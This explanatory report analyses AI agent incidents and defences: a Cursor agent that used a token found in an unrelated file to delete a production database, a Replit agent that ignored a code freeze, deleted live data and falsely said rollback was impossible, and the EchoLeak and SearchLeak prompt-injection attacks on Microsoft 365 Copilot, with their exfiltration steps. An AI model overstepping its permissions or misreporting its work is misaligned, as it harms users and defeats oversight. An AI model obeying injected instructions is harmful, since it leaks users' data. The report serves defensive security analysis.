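The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the software for testing changes before customers receive them, when it encountered what Crane calls a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that Railway attaches to a database or other service.

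To delete the volume, the agent needed access to Railway's API, through which programs send commands to Railway. It found a token in a file unrelated to its task. It then deleted the volume with a single web request containing the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The next day, a Saturday, rental firms no longer had any record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct later bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

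Neither account fully explains how work in staging affected production. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume in one environment. The agent's command specified a volume but no environment. If staging and production shared the volume's identifier, the command would have applied to both, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab confirms that they shared it.

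### How a token for web addresses could delete data

Crane had created the token so that Railway's command-line tool could add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which people reach a service. Railway does not restrict tokens by purpose. According to Railway's *Public API*, an account token permits any action its owner may take, in all of the owner's workspaces (groups of projects that a team can share). Because its owner could delete volumes, anyone holding the token could too.

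Abdelwahab lists four levels of access and confirms that PocketOS's token was at the broadest.

| Level | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token (the one in use) | Everything the owner can reach, in every workspace | Yes |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | Yes, if production was in that workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Probably, if issued for production; it should not have, if issued for staging |
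| OAuth | Whatever the user approves for an outside application | Only if the user had approved enough access |

Abdelwahab writes that "the right scope existed" but does not name it. The closest match is a project token for the one environment whose domains PocketOS wanted to change. If that environment was staging, Railway should have refused the request to delete a production volume. But custom domains usually point to the live service, and PocketOS would have needed a production token to change those. Railway describes project tokens by the environment they reach and mentions no limit on operations, so a production token might also have let the agent delete the database.

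This largely settles the disagreement about tokens. Crane complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", or unlimited in power. He is wrong about reach, since project and workspace tokens cover less than account tokens. He has a stronger case about which operations a token allows, because none of the three types that customers could create in the dashboard was limited to managing domains. Abdelwahab also accepts that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

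### An undo button on one route only

Railway's API deleted volumes immediately. If someone at PocketOS had deleted the volume through Railway's dashboard instead, the company would have had 48 hours to restore it, because the dashboard puts deleted volumes in a queue and emails the customer a restore link.

Another customer had discovered the difference 11 days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described using the same command to remove one of two conflicting volumes and choosing the wrong one. The customer did not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as the API documentation stated, and that the recovery period applied only to deletions made through the dashboard.

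Abdelwahab explains that Railway's API had always run a command as soon as the caller authenticated, and that customers' automated deployment scripts relied on this. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that the agent had called a "legacy endpoint", an old part of the API to which Railway had never added delayed deletion. His account makes the immediate deletion sound less deliberate, but the two explanations are compatible. Railway had built delayed deletion for people using its website and left it out of the route that programs use.

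### What happened to the backups

Crane found that the volume's backups had been deleted with it. Railway's *Backups* lists the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Before the incident, a customer posting as tlonny had worried in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* about losing a production database and its backups this way.

Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data, and he suspected it had no way to. Abdelwahab, however, writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has configured any, and that the deletion had only made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He does not say which copy Railway restored.

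Crane had good reason to be pessimistic, because Railway's staff had been telling customers much the same. In *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing* (2026), an employee wrote that Railway did not maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes. Support staff may have meant only backups that customers could restore themselves, or may not have known that Railway kept others. Either way, customers had little reason to rely on those other backups in their recovery plans.

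Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of the recovery, dated 27 April. Crane and Cooper both said publicly that it took 30 minutes once they were in contact. But Crane had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion and received a reply, so the 30 minutes covers only the end of a wait of about two days.

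### The wrong guess and the permission

The agent made at least two errors of judgement. It treated deletion as a reasonable response to a login problem, and apparently as one that would affect only staging. If the token had been valid only for staging, the same errors should have led Railway to refuse the request or, at worst, broken a test system. A person with the same permission could make an equally damaging mistake, as antjanlaban's loss shows.

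In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione, head of Keeper Security, called the incident "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy" rather than a hallucination. Keeper sells access controls, but he is mostly right, and Amazon made a similar argument in a dispute over an outage involving its coding agent Kiro. The token's permissions explain why the mistake was so destructive, but not why the agent made it. A developer who only narrows those permissions will still have an agent that deletes things to solve login problems.

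Critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane replied, according to Information Age. The reply is a fair description of what happened but a weak defence. Cursor's agent could read the file that contained the bearer token, so in practice it had the permissions of every usable credential it could reach, whatever PocketOS had intended.

The token also did not show who was acting. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API treated the request as it would one from a developer or a deployment script. An account token belongs to a person, so a log entry based on it alone would presumably name that person and not the agent, as the finance log did when the agent worked in Ruth's session. PocketOS knew what had happened because it had the agent's conversation.

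### A code freeze that was only an instruction

The agent had written rules, some supplied by Cursor and others added by Crane for the project. One rule that the agent later quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asks for them. The agent broke the obvious intention of this rule but arguably not its wording, because deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. People who write such rules cannot list every dangerous command in advance.

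A deletion nine months earlier shows the same weakness, though the agent's instruction was much plainer. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building and running applications. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

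Lemkin's freeze was a text instruction to the model and did not change what the agent's credentials allowed. HackerNoon notes that Replit applications at the time used one database for both development and live customer data, so an agent that could do its ordinary work could also destroy the live records. Lemkin also could not switch the agent to a discussion-only mode, because Replit did not yet have one, according to SaaStr.

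Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and began separating the two databases within days. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database. For most applications, the agent can still read live data through a read-only copy. If an agent ignores a freeze today, that copy should reject its changes, as Lemkin had expected the freeze to do.

Crane draws the same conclusion about system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. He calls them "advisory, not enforcing" and wants the limits in the API and the token system. Cursor's Plan Mode is supposed to restrict an agent to reading until the user approves its plan. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug in how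 the software enforced Plan Mode. A limit enforced by the service that holds the data would have worked despite the bug.

### Why the confession proves little

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. "I violated every principle I was given," it wrote, and said it had guessed instead of checking, acted without being asked, and not read Railway's documentation. Crane presents this as "the agent on the record, in writing". Most news reports quoted the agent's answer, and Guccione called it revealing.

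The text is poor evidence of why the agent issued the command. The model generated it afterward, in reply to a question from someone who had just lost a database, and could draw on the whole conversation, including the rules. It could easily have written a plausible admission whether or not that admission described the process that led to the command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* mentions research showing that agents can try to please their users. Asking again might also produce a different account. Creative Collaboration's *Why it’s a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) notes that a model's description of its own capabilities can vary between identical prompts.

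Lemkin's case shows how badly such statements can mislead. His agent told him that it had panicked when database queries came back empty, which nobody can check. It also told him, falsely, that a rollback, Replit's function for restoring an earlier state, was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, recounts that Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, he might have abandoned recoverable data. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation as saying that a rollback included database changes, but according to SaaStr the agent had no access to that part of the documentation.

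Lemkin's questions also shaped the agent's answers. Goedecke points out in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin even asked the agent for a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support staff. Because the agent wrote the apology on request, it is not evidence of why the agent acted.

Parts of the agent's confession may well be accurate, and an investigator could test some of them. A record of the agent's tool calls would show whether it opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume before deleting it. Anything the model wrote before the command would be better evidence of what it believed about staging than what it wrote afterwards, though even the earlier text might not fully reflect how it reached the decision. Crane's post includes the command and the confession, but none of the agent's output from before the deletion.

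### Which safeguards would have helped

Crane's first demand is a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. The usual objection to confirmation prompts is that an agent would simply confirm. This applies to one of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, because an agent that can send a deletion command can also look up the name and send it. Railway's command-line tool accepts a `--yes` option that confirms a volume deletion in advance, because scripts cannot respond to prompts.

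His other suggestions, approval by text message or email, are stronger if the agent cannot read the messages. A code from the developer's phone would serve the same purpose. The service would have to require approval on every route, since a prompt in the command-line tool does not stop a request sent directly to the API. Such approvals would interrupt legitimate automation and add to the approval fatigue that Surapani and colleagues warn about, so it makes sense to reserve them for the few irreversible operations.

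Even a prompt that the agent could answer itself might have helped a little. If the agent really believed that the volume belonged to staging, a message such as "this volume contains production data" would have contradicted that belief before any harm was done. The prompt would not have stopped an agent that was set on deleting the volume anyway.

Delayed deletion does not depend on the agent's judgement. A week after the incident, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that volume deletions through the API could now be undone for 48 hours, as in the dashboard. With this safeguard, PocketOS would still have gone offline, but Crane noticed the loss within minutes and could have reversed it himself. Of the safeguards Railway has added, this one is most clearly suited to the incident.

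In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer on the free plan could not redeploy a service because a deleted volume still counted towards the storage limit during the 48-hour grace period. Railway's support bot told another customer, in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), that nobody can shorten this period. The wait is annoying for anyone who meant to delete something, but if customers had an option to skip it, agents would also be able to skip it.

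The delay also protects against only one way of losing data. A reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, distinguishes deleting a volume, which a customer can undo, from wiping its contents. A command run inside the database can be just as destructive. A customer posting as docrocket-mad (2026) lost data this way and, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked Railway to search the disaster backups it had described after the PocketOS incident.

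Separate backups protect against all of these, provided the agent's credentials cannot reach them. Railway now delays deleting a volume and its backups, but its documentation still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups. For this, Railway recommends logical dumps, which are exports of the database's contents that the customer can keep elsewhere. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian investment fund worth $124 billion. The fund kept its data because it had a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). With nightly exports, PocketOS would have lost at most about a day of bookings instead of three months, although restoring the data would still have taken time.

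Of these measures, only narrower tokens could have made Railway refuse the command outright. A customer in a forum thread begun by mariocodesforfun had asked for read-only tokens to use with AI agents. By August 2026 Railway offered viewer, member or admin access to applications that connect through OAuth. The user selects the projects an application can access, and its access tokens expire after an hour. A viewer token should be unable to delete a volume, but it presumably could not change a domain either. Customers can still limit only which resources the tokens they create for scripts can reach, not which actions those tokens allow.

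Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's own connection for AI tools, which works through OAuth, leaves no token on disk and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, so his claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. The connection also would not have removed the token already on the developer's machine. The PocketOS agent searched for another credential when the one it had did not work, and an agent with a narrow token could do the same. Issuing narrow tokens therefore helps only if someone also finds the broad ones, revokes them and keeps their replacements where the agent cannot read them.

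## EchoLeak, 2025: an outside email makes use of an employee's permissions

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract company data by sending an employee one email. Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's Office applications, answers an employee's questions using whatever that employee is allowed to read. The attacker needed no stolen token, unlike the Drift thieves, and did not have to pose as anyone. Copilot identified the right employee and opened only what that employee could open, but the email's text influenced what Copilot did with the data, so the data could still leave the company.

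Aim called the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) EchoLeak. Microsoft has fixed it, and nobody is known to have used it against a customer.

### From an inbox to an outside server

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats, and adds relevant passages to the text the model reads. Only employees can use Copilot, but those passages can include a stranger's email because anyone can write to an employee.

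The researchers wrote an email whose instructions seemed to be meant for its human recipient. It never mentioned an AI, and it got past Microsoft's classifier for catching prompt injections. The email was also long and covered many common office topics, such as leave of absence, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it.

When the employee asked about one of those topics, the model read the attacker's instructions alongside the employee's data. The instructions were to put the most sensitive information available into the web address of an image. The chat window automatically tried to load the image, and the request carried the information out.

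Microsoft had two more defences at this stage. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers but missed some ways of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Teams service that fetched other addresses on request. The data could therefore reach the attacker's server through this Microsoft service.

Aim calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The email also told its recipient not to mention it, so Copilot's answer did not reveal the source. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information, Reddy and Gujral (2025) write that the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

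According to Ravia, the attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the chat history and the documents Copilot had retrieved. The employee could read more than that, but the email would have stayed in the mailbox, where Copilot could have retrieved it again for later questions.

### Five months to a fix

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, thought five months was a very long time to fix such a flaw, and said part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new type of vulnerability to them.

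Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips some links and images from outside content, and that Microsoft has reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages.

Microsoft said in its advisory that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public catalogue entry, includes a CISA assessment that also records no exploitation. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, by which they mean a working demonstration against a product in use. As with ServiceNow, outsiders rely largely on the vendor's records to conclude that no attack took place, and a separate Copilot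 fault in 2025 left some file access out of the audit log.

The catalogue entry also contains two severity scores, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. They differ partly because Microsoft treated the damage as extending beyond the component that contained the flaw. Microsoft's choice seems better, since the fault was in Copilot but the exposed data was in mailboxes and file stores.

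The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, a similar attack that the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026. The attacker put instructions in a link to a genuine Microsoft site, and one click made Copilot carry them out. The data again left in the address of an image, this time through Bing. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak too and reported no malicious use. Its earlier fix had closed the route that EchoLeak used, but Copilot could still follow an outsider's instructions while it had access to an employee's data.

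### Why the permission check found nothing wrong

Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that gets one with more rights to open protected files for it. This is the confused deputy problem that Hardy described at Tymshare. The sender had no access to Copilot or the files. Copilot could read the files because it was working for the employee, but it used them for the sender.

Suppose an employee asks Copilot on Monday to summarise a project, and it retrieves three internal documents. On Tuesday the employee asks again, and Copilot retrieves the same documents along with the attacker's email. On both days the permission system checks whether the employee may read each item. It correctly allows access every time, even to the email, because the attacker sent it to the employee. Requiring a second factor at sign-in or shortening the token lifetime would not change these results.

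On Tuesday, someone else's words led the model to pick out the data, and the data went to a different place than on Monday. The permission check doesn't cover either difference. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. Surapani and colleagues treat an inbox as both a resource that an agent needs permission to read and a source of text that strangers can write. They therefore want each authorisation decision to take account of where the content behind a request came from, as well as who delegated authority to the agent.

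As with Ruth's payment, tokens do not supply this information either, because a token's scope does not identify the task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) concludes that a server cannot distinguish one permitted action from another. An auditor who looked for refused file requests after EchoLeak would have found none, because the attack needed only files the employee could read.

SearchLeak could reach whatever the signed-in user could, so narrower permissions for employees would still reduce the loss. But Copilot has to read some private data to be useful, and the permission check cannot distinguish the employee's purposes from the sender's.

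Willison (2025) attributes such attacks to a combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these should stop the theft. Reddy and Gujral would remove the malicious text by having Copilot answer from internal sources unless the user explicitly asks for outside ones. They write that EchoLeak then "fails by design", but their table of defences marks the measure as failing against the final, automatic disclosure. They ran no experiments, so the table is theoretical. The restriction would also inconvenience anyone whose work is mostly corresponding with customers.

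### Rules on each tool call

Researchers often test defences against prompt injection in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks. Shi, He and colleagues used it to test their own system in *Progent* (2025). Its agents work in four settings: banking, the messaging service Slack, travel booking, and an office suite with email, calendars and files. Each test gives the agent an ordinary task and hides an attacker's instruction in the data a tool returns.

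The tests measure how often the agent carries out the attacker's task and how often it completes the user's task. Both figures matter because an agent that refused every tool call would be safe but useless.

Progent places a check between the agent and its tools. A policy lists which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and the check blocks any call that no rule allows. Suppose Ruth asks the invoice agent to send the printing firm a payment confirmation at the address in her request. The policy contains one rule for email:

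```
allow send_email when to == "accounts@printer.example"
```

The agent then reads the invoice, where an attacker has added a line asking it to send a copy to `refunds@other.example`. If the model proposes an email to that address, no rule matches, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error message. The agent can still send the confirmation to the printing firm. Progent can block the call without detecting that the added line is an attack, whereas Microsoft's classifier had to detect that the email was one.

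Writing such a rule for every request would take Ruth longer than sending the email herself, so a language model drafts the policy from her request before it sees any outside data. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, then compares the old and new policies. If the new policy allows no calls that the old one didn't, the change is a narrowing and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change, such as adding the attacker's address to Ruth's rule, is an expansion and needs approval.

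Shi and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 both as the agent's model and to write the policies. They tried several ways of handling changes:

| Handling of the policy | Successful attacks in AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| Initial policy with no later changes | 2.5% |
| Automatic approval of every expansion | 1.0% |
| Automatic refusal of every expansion | Slightly under 1.0% |
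| Human review of the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that in their main test, which approved every expansion, the agent kept its rate of completing users' tasks with and without an attack. Refusing every expansion is safer but can prevent legitimate work. In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, and the agent finds out that it needs to post on Slack only when it reads the list.

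The 1.0% is a good result, but it does not test the solver's main guarantee, that permissions cannot grow without approval, because every expansion was approved. The rate was low because GPT-4o usually wrote suitable rules and seldom added the attacker's calls to them. Attacks that targeted the policy updates directly raised the success rate only marginally. The 0% depends on a reviewer who never allows unrestricted money transfers and rejects every malicious address, and a tired employee would probably do worse.

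Shi and colleagues found that 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed the user's approval. Approving these is far less work than confirming every tool call, though the percentage alone does not show how many times a user would have to stop during a typical task.

GPT-4o was also easy to attack by later standards. Claude Sonnet 4 carried out 6.8% of the attacks without Progent and 0.5% with it. For Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the figures were 4.8% and 0.3%. Better models therefore reduce the problem considerably, and Progent's rules still stop most of the remaining attacks.

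Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent is not designed to stop attacks that use only the calls a task needs. They also tested Progent on Agent Security Bench (ASB), where it reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. When people who knew which tools to trust wrote the rules by hand, the rate fell to zero.

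Progent would probably not have stopped EchoLeak. Copilot put the data in an answer and the employee's browser made the outgoing request, so Copilot did not call a tool to send the data. The Progent paper (Shi et al.) excludes attacks that affect only an agent's text output. To cover EchoLeak, an application would also have to check what happens when it displays an answer.

### Choosing permissions for a whole task

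*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a least-privilege framework for tool-calling agents that restricts permissions for a task rather than the arguments of each call. The framework arranges permissions in a hierarchy, so that a broad permission covers the narrower ones below it, and selects the least permissive set that covers the agent's plan. An agent that only has to find a meeting should get permission to read the calendar but not to change it. Grouping permissions is also meant to reduce how often users have to confirm an action. Zhou and Zhang count MiniScope among the designs that keep credentials with an intermediary. That arrangement would have helped at PocketOS if it had covered the token in the unrelated file.

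There may be no single smallest set of permissions. Suppose an agent can find a delivery date in either the calendar or a mail folder. Permission to read one does not include permission to read the other, so neither choice is narrower. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses a cost model to make such choices and does not discuss whether the best answer is unique. Whoever sets the costs therefore decides which data is more sensitive.

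If MiniScope's permissions are as coarse as ordinary OAuth scopes, they also cannot replace Ruth's email rule, because her task and the attacker's message both require permission to send email. PAuth, the system proposed in *Beyond OAuth*, instead authorises the particular operation that the user's task implies, including its details. In tests on AgentDojo and a separate deployment of the OpenClaw agent, it allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. These are excellent results, but a fixed set of attacks cannot show how PAuth would fare against an attacker who had studied it.

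Developers have to add checks like these themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents, and found that they controlled which tools an agent had but did not authorise each call by default. With such a framework's default settings, Ruth's company could give the agent an email tool or withhold it, but could not limit whom the agent emailed.

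### Tracking where the data came from

The rule in Ruth's example works because her request contains the right address. Suppose instead that she asks the agent to find the address, and the policy temporarily allows any recipient. The agent takes `refunds@other.example` from the attacker's line, and the model that writes the policy limits the rule to that address. The solver compares the calls that the two policies allow but doesn't check where the addresses came from. Because the new rule allows fewer calls, the solver would classify the change as a narrowing and apply it without anyone's approval.

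CaMeL and Fides, two systems from 2025 that Shi and colleagues describe briefly, address this by tracking data. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, works out from the user's request which steps the agent will take and how data may move between them. Text that the agent reads later cannot change the steps. For Ruth, the plan might be to look up the firm in the supplier directory and send the confirmation to the address listed there. The invoice could not add another email to the plan or change where the address comes from.

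Fides, by Costa and colleagues, labels data and carries the labels along as the agent uses the data. One label records how confidential the data is, and another records how trustworthy its source is. The address in the attacker's line would be labeled untrusted, and a rule could stop the agent from using untrusted data as a recipient. In EchoLeak, the internal documents would have been labeled confidential. If the application had treated loading an outside image as a disclosure, it could have refused to put text from those documents into the image's address.

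CaMeL and Fides both require more preparation than Progent, which developers can add without changing the agent's internal design. According to Shi and colleagues, who developed Progent, CaMeL requires changes to that design and affects how well the agent performs its tasks, while Fides requires someone to label the data sources in advance. They compared Progent with simpler defences, including repeated instructions and injection detectors, but not with CaMeL or Fides, so their experiments do not show which of the three best balances safety with completing tasks.

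In the same comparison, the detectors missed many attacks and raised many false alarms. This fits what happened at Microsoft, where a carefully worded email passed the classifier. Ravia considers such emails inherently hard to detect because their instructions could plausibly be meant for a person.

### Permitted calls that add up to a disclosure

All these systems depend on a person or a model writing the right rules. Ruth's rule limits the recipient but not the contents of the email. An attacker could get the agent to include another supplier's bank details in the message to the printing firm, and the call would still match the rule. A stricter rule could fix the text of the confirmation, but then the agent could not add an explanation when the firm had a question. Zhou and Zhang also note that translating a requirement into a rule can change its meaning, and the system then reliably enforces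 the wrong restriction.

Even correct rules for individual calls may not be enough. An agent that prepares a budget may need to read the salary file and post updates in a channel that outside contractors can see. Each permission is reasonable, but using one after the other can disclose everyone's salary. Removing either permission would prevent the leak but also stop the agent from doing part of its work. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on such combinations as one of the two main unresolved gaps in authorisation for agents.

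Some systems do examine sequences of actions. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, which keeps a history of the session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. It could block the agent from posting in the contractors' channel once the agent had read the salary file. For this to work, someone must already have listed that combination as prohibited, and the system must decide on requests one at a time. If it handled both requests at once, it could approve them before either appeared in the history. Other systems look for patterns across recorded calls, which works only if the monitor sees all of them.

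The problem is harder when two agents share the work. If one reads the salaries and passes a summary to another that posts it, neither agent's history contains the full sequence. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes that companies examine at the design stage how their agents' permissions combine, so that they can redesign risky combinations or require approval for them.

Data labels could help, because the salary figures would stay marked confidential whichever agent held them. The labels would have to be kept through every summary and transfer between agents. A budget update based partly on salaries would also be restricted, even if it revealed nobody's pay. A company that labelled most of its internal files confidential would have to approve many harmless messages or write exceptions, and each exception would need as much care as the original rule.

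## Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025: file access missing from the audit log

After an attack like EchoLeak, an investigator would want to know which files Copilot had read, but until August 2025 the audit log did not always record them. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the log could omit the file. A user needed no stolen credential or technical skill to cause the omission, which sometimes happened by accident.

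Zack Korman, technology chief at the security training company Pistachio, noticed the problem on 4 July 2025. According to his account for Pistachio, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he found it by accident when he was trying to generate log entries to test a product feature and they turned out to be unreliable.

### A summary without a link

When a user asks Copilot to summarise a file, Microsoft 365 is supposed to write a `CopilotInteraction` entry to the audit log. If the user opens the file directly, the entry is `FileAccessed` instead. Korman thinks this distinction is correct, because in the first case the user sees the contents only through Copilot.

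Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* defines the entry's `AccessedResources` field as references to all the files and documents that Copilot used for its response. The two entries below are simplified. The first is what Ruth's employer should find after she asks Copilot to summarize a budget. The second is what the employer might have found if she had also asked Copilot to leave out the link.

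```
user=ruth operation=CopilotInteraction AccessedResources=[budget.xlsx]
user=ruth operation=CopilotInteraction AccessedResources=[]
```

In the second case, the log probably still showed that the user had talked to Copilot, although Korman calls it "empty". *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, describes an entry for the conversation that lacked the file's name.

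An empty `AccessedResources` field can be normal. One of Microsoft's sample entries, from a user working in Word, has nothing in that field and lists the open document in another. A general question that needs no files could presumably leave it empty too. A search for empty fields would therefore have returned ordinary entries along with the faulty ones.

The trick worked on any file, including those the user had never opened through Copilot. Korman concludes that the audit log of any organisation with Copilot licences is probably wrong. He doesn't say how often the fault occurred, so his claim is hard to check, but a fault found by chance during routine testing is unlikely to be rare.

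### Six weeks to a fix, and no notice to customers

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft immediately. On 7 July Microsoft changed the report's status to "reproducing", meaning its staff were trying to confirm the fault. When Korman went to collect more evidence on 10 July, Copilot already behaved differently. He asked what was happening, and Microsoft changed the status to "develop" without explanation. On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August.

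Microsoft could have started much earlier, because Michael Bargury, chief technology officer at the security company Zenity, had described the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to the heise online article *AI assistant*. Anyone who heard the talk had a year to use the trick. The article's headline says that Copilot "falsified" access logs, which is too strong if it suggests that entries were altered or that the fault was deliberate. The known fault is that entries were missing from the log.

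Korman asked Microsoft for a CVE number, the public identifier that both EchoLeak and the ServiceNow flaw received. Microsoft first replied that it assigns these numbers when customers have to take action, and that this fix would reach them automatically. This contradicted its own policy in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), in which it had promised numbers for critical flaws in cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. When Korman pointed this out, Microsoft said it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". On 14 August it told him it did not plan to inform customers.

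Korman accepts that the second reason fits Microsoft's policy but objects to the policy. Under the CVE programme's rules, a supplier should assign a number if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the supplier needs to act or assess a risk. Microsoft had stressed the "or" when it announced its policy. Customers had nothing to install, but they still needed to assess the risk, because only they knew which investigations and compliance reports had relied on the log. Korman has the better argument. Even without a CVE number, Microsoft could have sent its customers a notice.

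### A log that follows the answer instead of the read

Korman received no technical explanation, so the cause is a matter of inference. Asking Copilot to omit the link also removed the file from the log. The simplest explanation is that Copilot, or the software around it, compiled the log entry from the sources attached to the finished answer. The order of events would have been:

1. Copilot retrieves the file and passes its text to the model.
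2. The model writes an answer, with or without a reference to the file.
3. The software logs the files to which the answer refers.

This would also explain the accidental cases, since a model sometimes leaves out a reference without being asked. Other designs could produce the same symptom, such as a single internal list of sources that supplied both the links and the log.

Logging the file at the first step would avoid the problem, because nothing the model writes afterwards could affect the entry. Drawing on compliance work, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) similarly says that software should create the record when the event happens rather than reconstruct it after the task is finished.

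If the inference is right, the fault could also have affected the logging of attacks by outsiders. In EchoLeak, the answer that hid the attacker's email from the employee might have kept it out of the log as well. Nobody has shown that this happened, and Microsoft may have had other internal records when it concluded that no one had exploited EchoLeak.

Office 365 for IT Pros tested the repair by asking Copilot to summarise a document without including a link or reference. The log entry listed the files Copilot had reviewed. This single test shows that Microsoft closed the route Korman reported, but other wordings or file types could behave differently.

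### Why a missing entry misleads

A single missing entry in a log that otherwise looks normal is more likely to mislead investigators than the loss of an hour of logs in a server failure, even though the failure destroys more information. Investigators know they cannot say what happened during the lost hour, but if only the entry for a file access is missing, they may wrongly conclude that nobody read the file.

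*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) builds this difference into a method for checking what organisations say about their agents. Suppose a firm says a person approves every external email. An auditor can find that the records contradict this claim, support it, or leave it undecidable. An email with no recorded approval contradicts the claim only if the approval log is complete. If part of the log is lost, the verdict has to be "undecidable". Because of the gap Korman discovered, auditors who treated Copilot's log as complete could have judged a claim supported or contradicted when the correct verdict was "undecidable".

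Korman gives the example of investigating an employee who collects files before leaving to start a competing business. Downloading the files would leave a record, but having Copilot summarize them might not have, even though the summaries could contain everything the competitor needed.

In a lawsuit, a missing log entry might lead an employer to wrongly clear an employee or fail to find documents it has a duty to hand over. Office 365 for IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave's point that if records show Copilot consulted certain files for a user, the other side may demand those files as potentially relevant. The employer could easily overlook files that Copilot consulted without a log entry.

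Korman notes that some US companies that handle medical records rely on Microsoft's log to meet the technical requirements of HIPAA, the federal law on health information. Such a company may have certified in good faith, but wrongly, that it could account for all access to patients' files.

The fix applies only to new entries, so earlier file access is still missing from the log. A company that kept the text of its employees' conversations with Copilot could search them for summaries that match a sensitive file, but this is slow, and someone must first suspect a particular file or employee.

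### What a record of an agent's action needs

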